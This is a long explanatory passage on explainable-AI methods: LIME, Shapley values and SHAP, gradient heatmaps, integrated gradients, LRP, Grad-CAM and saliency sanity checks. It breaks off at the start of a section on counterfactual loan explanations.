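LIME and anchors need no gradients or labels, but they need many queries to the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop using 5,000 samples, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. Both methods also need a sensible way to alter the input. Deleting a word from a long review usually leaves it readable, but there is no obvious equivalent for a patient's blood pressure.

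LIME also depends on the model being roughly linear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the local fit is and showing the user the result. Anchors can handle interactions between words, such as "not bad", but they become unwieldy when almost any change to the input changes the output.

LIME and anchors both suit debugging, where a developer can follow up a suspicious word or patch with a direct test. Using them to give the official reason for a decision is riskier. By the standards of the first section, LIME has well-known software, but the quantity it computes varies between packages. The original Python package uses fixed bins, the R package localModel makes new bins for each input, and iml uses none, so they can give different quantities for the same prediction. Anchors are more clearly defined once the user has fixed the altered inputs and the required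 precision. A global surrogate is the easiest of the three to define and check, and it is a sensible first attempt if the analyst reports its errors by group.

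## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shapley values leave less to choose than LIME, whose weights depend on a neighbourhood width that someone has to pick. Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the best-known method of feature attribution. The rule gives a single answer once someone has defined what a model predicts when some of its features are absent, but that is hard to define.

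### Averaging over every order

A cooperative game consists of players and a value function v, where v(S) is the amount a group S would earn by itself. In an explanation, the players are the features and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. If the players join one at a time, the amount each one adds may depend on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

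*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected risk is 40 when only one of them is known.

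| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 60 |

As a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

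The Shapley values sum to the model's prediction minus its average prediction over the baseline, here 80 − 20 = 60. With all features known, v is the model's prediction, and with none known it is the baseline average. In any one order, adding the features one at a time moves v from v(no features) to v(all features), so their contributions sum to the difference. Because this holds for every order, it also holds for the average over orders.

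Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two.

Additivity is convenient for a model that sums the outputs of many trees, because an explainer can treat each tree separately. But users need not require all four axioms, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping symmetry, dummy or additivity allows other attribution rules. An impossibility theorem also limits what a reader can infer from attributions that are both efficient and additive.

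Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values from another property, consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, the feature's value must not fall. An older method for trees lacks this property because it adds features in only one order, that of the tree's own splits. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a tree that predicts risk is changed to add 10 points for anyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. The older method then lowers the cough's contribution from 40 to 25, although the cough now matters more. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

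They also showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is mild evidence that Shapley values match people's idea of fairness, at least with two symptoms.

### A model cannot leave a feature out

A worker can stay at home, but a credit model that expects an income needs a number in that position. Someone therefore has to define v(S) for every incomplete set of features. There are two main definitions:

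- The interventional definition (also called marginal) keeps the input's values for the features in S, fills in the others from baseline rows, and averages the model's predictions: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional definition (also called observational) averages the predictions only over cases that share the input's values for the features in S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two definitions differ in whether they use the known features to fill in the missing ones. If a 19-year-old's work experience is missing, the interventional definition may fill in thirty years, while the conditional definition uses the experience of other 19-year-olds.

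Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The model is f = x₁. The features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal chance. The table shows v(S) for the input (1, 1):

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
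| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional definition, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional definition, knowing the first feature also gives the value of the other, so whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the second adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 and 0.25. Both pairs of values sum to 0.5, the prediction minus the average, but the conditional values give x₂ half the credit even though the model ignores it.

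This doesn't violate the dummy property, because the axioms guarantee nothing about f. They apply only to the game that the conditional definition sets up, and x₂ does add something in that game.

For f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, the other model from the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, both definitions give each feature a value of 0.25. The conditional values are therefore the same for both models. The interventional values differ, but again only because they are computed using inputs that never occur. This second model is also a small exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two definitions give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent, though they are surely right that the value function is often the most consequential choice.

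### Which definition is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however age and experience are related in the world, and that the way to measure an input's effect is to change it while leaving the other inputs alone. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, found these hard to compute, and approximated them by assuming independent features, which amounts to using the interventional definition. Janzing and colleagues therefore think the software was right and the theory behind it wrong, and that researchers who later tried to improve the approximation made it worse.

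Kumar and colleagues object to both definitions. They object to the interventional one because it runs the model on off-distribution inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. They cite work by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

They object that, under the conditional definition, the answer depends on which features are listed. In the example of f = x₁, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.5 if it is the only feature in the explanation, 0.25 with one copy listed beside it, and 0.05 with nine copies, even though the model is the same in each case. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures for a sensitive feature because one included a close proxy.

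*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. It recommends interventional values for someone refused a loan, who wants an account that is "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about one particular model and wants an account that is "true to the data", so the paper recommends conditional values in that case.

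They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those that the Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what resetting it removes. For genes, they took measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. At each cutoff in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40. Their model was a lasso, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and discard the rest, and the conditional values returned some credit to the discarded genes. An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated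 genes, also spread the credit with interventional values, so a biologist could change the model instead of switching to conditional values.

Auditors sometimes want a method that gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features in the model. Auditors can also use conditional values to detect that a model depends on a sensitive feature through proxies after its developers have removed that feature. Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis can find proxies too.

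Another definition is based on what would happen to the remaining features if someone changed a feature in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the attributions then depend on the causal structure. In the example f = x₁, if x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each gets 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, x₂ gets zero. This definition is appealing when the causes are known, but few people know them for a table of 50 features.

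Practice has not converged on one definition. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used open-source packages compute interventional values, while *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional ones. For explaining what the model itself does with its inputs, the interventional definition is the better default because it assigns zero to any input the model ignores. The user still needs to check how strange some of the artificial rows are.

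### From a million subsets to a fraction of a second

With d features, there are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, which is 1,048,576 for 20 features and over a billion for 30. Interventional values also require averaging over baseline rows for each set, so with 100 rows, one exact explanation of a 20-feature model takes about 105 million predictions.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and evaluates only a sample of the sets:

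1. Draw a number of feature sets.
2. For each set S, keep the input's values for the features in S, fill in the rest from baseline rows, and average the model's predictions.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which features were in S, giving each set the weight w(S) below.
4. Read off the coefficients, which are the estimated Shapley values.

The weight is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

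where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With 20 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.05 and a set of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. Nearly empty and nearly full sets count most because they show what a feature does almost alone and what it adds to almost everything else. The formula gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, so the algorithm forces the fit to be exact there, and the values add up even when the sample is small.

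KernelSHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression return the Shapley values if it uses every set of inputs, and that LIME's usual weights do not. In their experiments, KernelSHAP needed fewer predictions to reach similar accuracy than sampling random orders of the inputs did.

When KernelSHAP is used to estimate conditional values, it assumes that the known features are independent of the missing ones. For interventional values, this independence is part of the definition rather than an assumption. Kumar and colleagues list KernelSHAP among the methods that, for this reason, compute something other than their stated target.

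TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, is much faster but works only for trees and sums of trees. A brute-force calculation would go through each tree once for every feature set. TreeSHAP goes through each tree only once, tracking what share of the sets of each size would reach each branch, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on set size. This cuts the running time from the order of T × L × 2ᵈ to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves, d the number of features and D the greatest depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

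TreeSHAP is exact only under its own definition of a missing feature. When the original version reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Lundberg and colleagues intended this to estimate the conditional expectation, but a tree contains no information about features it never uses. For a tree that computes f = x₁, the original algorithm gives the two features 0.5 and 0, but the true conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25. A later version fills in missing features from baseline rows to compute interventional values.

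The same method can also separate interactions from the effects of single features. In the fever and cough model, each symptom has a main effect of 20, and the remaining 20 points come from their interaction. Ordinary Shapley values split those 20 points equally, giving each symptom 30, so a reader cannot tell from them that either symptom alone gives a risk of zero.

Computing conditional Shapley values for an arbitrary model requires a separate model of how the features depend on one another, and any error in that second model carries over into the explanation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with interventional values. Chen and colleagues derived a method for linear models that assumes normally distributed features, and found that the estimates converged more slowly as correlations between the features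 increased.

### Zero for the feature that decides the output

Another objection applies even when all features are independent and the two definitions therefore coincide. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They found classifiers for which irrelevant features had larger Shapley values than relevant ones. These classifiers had only yes/no features, and the researchers assumed that all inputs were equally likely.

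Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a later example with two features, again with all inputs equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees an output of 1 and x₂ makes no difference. Yet the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25.

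The Shapley value of zero for x₁ is calculated correctly. The average output is 0.75. Learning first that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Learning first that x₂ = 1 raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and then learning that x₁ = 1 lowers it by 0.25. The two effects of x₁ cancel, much as opposite effects cancel in a partial dependence plot. Defenders of Shapley values can fairly answer the claim that the values are wrong by saying that they divide a difference from the average and were never meant to identify which features guarantee an output. That answer doesn't help a user who sees a zero and concludes that x₁ didn't matter.

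Some of the critics' other examples are less persuasive. One relies on averaging class labels numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities. Sarpong and Commey avoid this problem by explaining the model's score for one class. However, Létoffé and colleagues also describe misleading values for continuous models, where the objection to averaging class labels doesn't apply.

The critics also quote other researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its contributions to discoveries, and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee by May 2025. The critics answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP reassessed. Their constructed examples prove that the failure can happen, but cannot show how often it changes a conclusion about a model that people use.

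*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the value function and keeps Shapley's rule. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the example above, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

However, the corrected scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and they no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. For the credit score from the first section, 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt, neither feature alone guarantees the exact score, so income and debt get 0.5 each whatever their coefficients. For numerical outputs, the user can choose how large a change in the output must be to count, but then the result depends on that threshold.

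Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, their program for the corrected scores, with the SHAP package on eleven datasets. For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so the guarantee covers only that sample. The researchers scored the similarity of the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.41 on spam and 0.00 on handwritten digits, which is more mixed than their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation. A low overlap shows only that the two programs measure different things.

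### How mature the method is

A Shapley value is exactly defined once the user has chosen the value function, the baseline and the output to explain. The phrase "the SHAP value of income" leaves all three unspecified. An exact algorithm exists for tree models, but estimates for other models have sampling error, which statisticians are now developing ways to quantify.

The software is well maintained. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a new version of the Python package in May 2026, and TreeSHAP is part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard libraries for building tree models. Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, maintains the R package shapr for conditional values and updated it in January 2026. The institute put a Python version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in August 2025, according to its *py changelog*. Some surprising gaps remain. *When Explanations Cannot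 Be Read* found that SHAP's default plots scrambled feature names in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, making them unreadable, although the values beside them were correct.

There is much less evidence that the method helps with real tasks. The 34 volunteers judged whether a division seemed natural, and the loan applicants of Chen and colleagues were hypothetical. Citations also do not show how many companies rely on the method. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 75% of firms already use AI, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, whether or not firms explain its outputs. A bank that gives SHAP values to a regulator should also state the value function, the baseline and the output scale, because nobody else can reproduce the values without them.

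## Gradients and heatmaps for neural networks

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many to compute a Shapley value for each by brute force. But the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, and one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every input. Gradient methods turn these slopes into an attribution for each pixel, usually viewed as a heatmap over the image.

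These methods need a differentiable model and access to its gradients. That rules out decision trees, whose output is flat between splits.

### The slope at the input

For an image classifier, let f be the score for one class, such as "bird". The gradient for pixel i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the bird score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. A saliency map usually shows the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel. For the bank's linear credit score, the gradient consists of the coefficients, 4 for income and −2 for debt, and is the same for every applicant. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, but not how much of a particular applicant's score came from income.

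Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, it gives 160 for income and −60 for debt. These sum to 100, the difference between the applicant's score of 400 and the 300 that the model gives someone with no income and no debt. So for a linear model, gradient × input is an attribution with an implicit baseline of zero.

In deep networks the gradient often jumps about from pixel to pixel, and the map looks like static. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of N copies of the input, each with random noise added:

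SG(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + gₙ)/∂x,

where the noise gₙ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The averaged map looks cleaner, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. The user has to choose σ, much as a user of LIME has to choose a neighbourhood width.

### When the model is already certain

Gradients can miss an important input when the model's output has saturated, meaning that it no longer changes as the input increases. Suppose a model has one input and computes f = min(x, 1). The output rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no importance, even though x is the model's only input. Saturation is common in classifiers when the input contains more evidence than the classification requires.

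Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate integrated gradients. Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

From a baseline of 0, the path to x = 2 has a slope of 1 for its first half and 0 for its second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. Other choices give other answers:

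| Method, for f = min(x, 1) at x = 2 | Attribution to x |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1.5 | 0 |

SmoothGrad detects the slope only through the noisy copies that land below 1. The zero in the last row is correct, because the output is 1 at both 1.5 and 2 and there is no difference to explain. A user who wanted to know why the output is high would need a baseline where it is low.

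### The axioms of integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy several axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this in the example above.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their layers are built.
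- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This is the efficiency property of Shapley values.
- Dummy, linearity and symmetry: these correspond closely to the dummy, additivity and symmetry properties of Shapley values.

The original paper argued that these properties single out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms. Regardless of uniqueness, axioms do not settle which attribution is right. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley values split the credit equally because neither feature can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan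 and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to this difference, so users can check the total and add points if it is too far off.

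Choosing the baseline is harder. The usual one for images is solid black, but any pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the blackest fur still gets no credit. The points along the path are also dimmed copies of the photograph, and the network may have seen few such images in training.

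### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the score itself back through the network instead of a slope:

1. Run the network on the input and treat the score for the chosen class as the total relevance.
2. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed.
3. Repeat for the layer below, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

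In its basic form, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 5 received 6 from one unit and 4 from another, it sends back 3 and 2. The shares always sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the layer-wise conservation principle.

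Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy conservation, so conservation alone does not determine the attributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. In one experiment in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues used one rule for the first layer, another for the pooling layers, a third for the convolutional layers, with a setting that changed with depth, and a fourth for the final layers. LRP also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but get different LRP attributions. However, for networks that use only ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and have no constant terms, a standard version of LRP gives exactly the same result as gradient × input.

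### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM asks which of these maps matter for a class and adds them up:

1. Take the feature maps A¹, A², … from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of each map, and average it over the map. This average is the map's weight, αₖ.
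3. Add the maps together using these weights, and set negative values to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

As a formula,

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Z is the number of cells in a map. The explainer needs the network's internal activations as well as its gradients. The last layer often has only 7 × 7 cells, so in an image of 224 × 224 pixels each cell stands for a square of 32 × 32. The smooth contours of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from the enlargement and contain no finer information. Unlike integrated gradients, its values do not add up to the prediction or to a difference between predictions.

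### From convolutional networks to transformers

Transformers cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to mix information between them. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients run on them unchanged, while Grad-CAM needs the patches arranged back into a grid first. That doesn't guarantee the maps are still good. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 photographs. The table gives the share of each map's heat that fell inside the outline of the labelled object. A random map would score 0.18.

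| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM still works well on the plain transformer but fails on the model with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. In that model, every cell of the last layer combines information from the whole image, so a highlighted cell need not reflect the part of the image at its position. Integrated gradients did worse on the plain transformer. Their highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object in 92% of images for ResNet-50 but in only 64% for ViT-B/16, compared with about 61% expected for a random pixel.

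These scores measure whether a heatmap highlights the object, not whether it reflects how the model made its prediction. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and score badly. The eight models also differ in size, so attention design may not explain all the differences in their scores.

LRP needs new rules for every new kind of layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early versions for transformers applied its rules only to the attention blocks and skipped the other main component. AttnLRP, a more recent version, covers standard attention, but Nishankar and colleagues could use it on only one of their seven transformer-type models because it has no rules for the attention in the other six. On that one, its hottest pixel landed in the box in 83% of images. *Always Keep Your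 Promises* (2025) proposes a way round the problem: apply LRP to the elementary operations that the software records as it runs any network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version for transformers that needs just one backward pass, with modified gradients multiplied by the input. (Attribution over text has further problems of its own.)

### Would the heatmap change if the model knew nothing?

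*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that compare a trained network's heatmaps with those of a network that has learned nothing useful.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses in the training data are random, the heatmap cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

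They ran the weight test on a large network for photographs and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They also tested guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces crisp, attractive pictures.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
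| SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. SmoothGrad also passes, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that its map turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

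Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and involves no trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map will easily take it as proof that the network relied on the bird. Gradient × input preserves the outline because it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. Even if the gradient were replaced with random numbers, the black background in a picture of a digit would stay black and the digit would remain visible.

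### Objections to the test

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients against an earlier workshop version of the work, which measured the similarity between maps after removing their signs. About 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns them zero for any network, which pushes the correlation towards 1. Among the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Two random maps multiplied by the same image have an average correlation of 0.42, so the image accounts for all the remaining similarity. With the signs kept, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

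This argument defends the attribution values well, but it is less convincing for the heatmaps, because many of them show only absolute values and a viewer would still see a digit. Sundararajan and Taly themselves wanted more work on how people read the maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the failed sanity checks to the choice of task. When an image contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so its map can match the trained network's without any fault in the explainer. Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld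 still accept that an explainer must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to tell good methods from bad.

Binder and colleagues found two further problems with the randomisation test. The usual similarity measure favours noisy maps, because two unrelated noisy maps have almost nothing in common. An explainer that returned random numbers would therefore score very well. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no network built on them can, so a faithful map should give the grass low relevance both before and after randomisation. In tests that cover parts of the image and measure the change in output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient methods that do better under randomisation. Binder and some of these colleagues also helped invent LRP, as Sundararajan and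 Taly had helped invent integrated gradients. Their involvement doesn't affect the argument about noise, which is a theorem.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) developed two corrected versions of the test. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. On one network this reduced the largest gap between methods only from 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounted for a small part of the differences. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, which avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel.

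Researchers still use the original randomisation test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to a new masking method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector. After full randomisation, the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4% on average, so the maps were not just edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) got the opposite result for a version of LRP. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00. Binder's argument predicts some similarity here, but a network with random final layers can no longer tell the classes apart, so a map that stays the same cannot explain why the original network chose one class over another.

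The test is therefore better for rejecting explainers than for ranking them. If a map survives full randomisation, that is strong evidence against the explainer, but passing the test proves little because random noise also passes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, repeats the original 2018 paper's warning that looking at the map is no substitute for testing it. Deletion and retraining tests measure faithfulness more directly but have their own difficulties.

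### From a hot region to a fault

Attributions have exposed faults in neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although their neighbours differed, which makes no chemical sense. The network could not distinguish atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds because its design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

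The chemists' heatmap provided a clue, but finding the fault required inspecting the architecture. Image heatmaps also need a follow-up check. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse" and the heatmap highlights a photographer's watermark in the corner. This is an excellent lead, but the map does not show whether the network responds to the letters, their brightness or any sharp edges in that corner. With Grad-CAM, the highlighted cell might also cover some grass beside the watermark. To test these possibilities, the developer can remove the watermark from pictures of horses and paste it onto pictures of cars.

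It is even easier to read too much into a heatmap that highlights the expected place. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network's prediction for a retinal scan, their method gave positive attributions to the edges of the lesions and negative ones to the interiors. They inferred that the network focuses on the boundaries, but it could be using the colour, contrast or shape there, and a doctor might trust one of these more than another. They acknowledge that their method does not show how features interact or what logic the network follows.

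Integrated gradients are the most mature of these methods. Their target is exactly defined once the user has chosen the output and the baseline, and the user can check the sum of the attributions for numerical error. Grad-CAM is also well defined for a given layer, and it is fast. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it took 0.03 seconds per image, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients and 11 for covering the image patch by patch. LRP is less settled because its result depends on the rules used for each layer. The standard LRP implementation in Captum, a widely used library of explainers for neural networks, could not run on any of the eight models in the benchmark.

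## Counterfactual explanations and the legal duty to explain decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output: "With an income of 40,000, you would have got the loan." An applicant who has just been refused a loan may care more about this than about an attribution or heatmap, which divides the score among the inputs. European law now gives many applicants a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court has suggested that something close to a counterfactual explanation may be enough.

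### Finding the closest input with a different outcome

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced the method in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For an input x, it looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the person's actual data. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

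The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ,

where MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. A change therefore counts as large if it is large compared with the usual differences between people.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if

0.05 × income − 0.5 × missed payments ≥ 1,

with income in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 0.5, so the bank refuses. An income of 40 would bring the score to exactly 1, and so would one missed payment fewer. Which of these is closer depends on the scaling:

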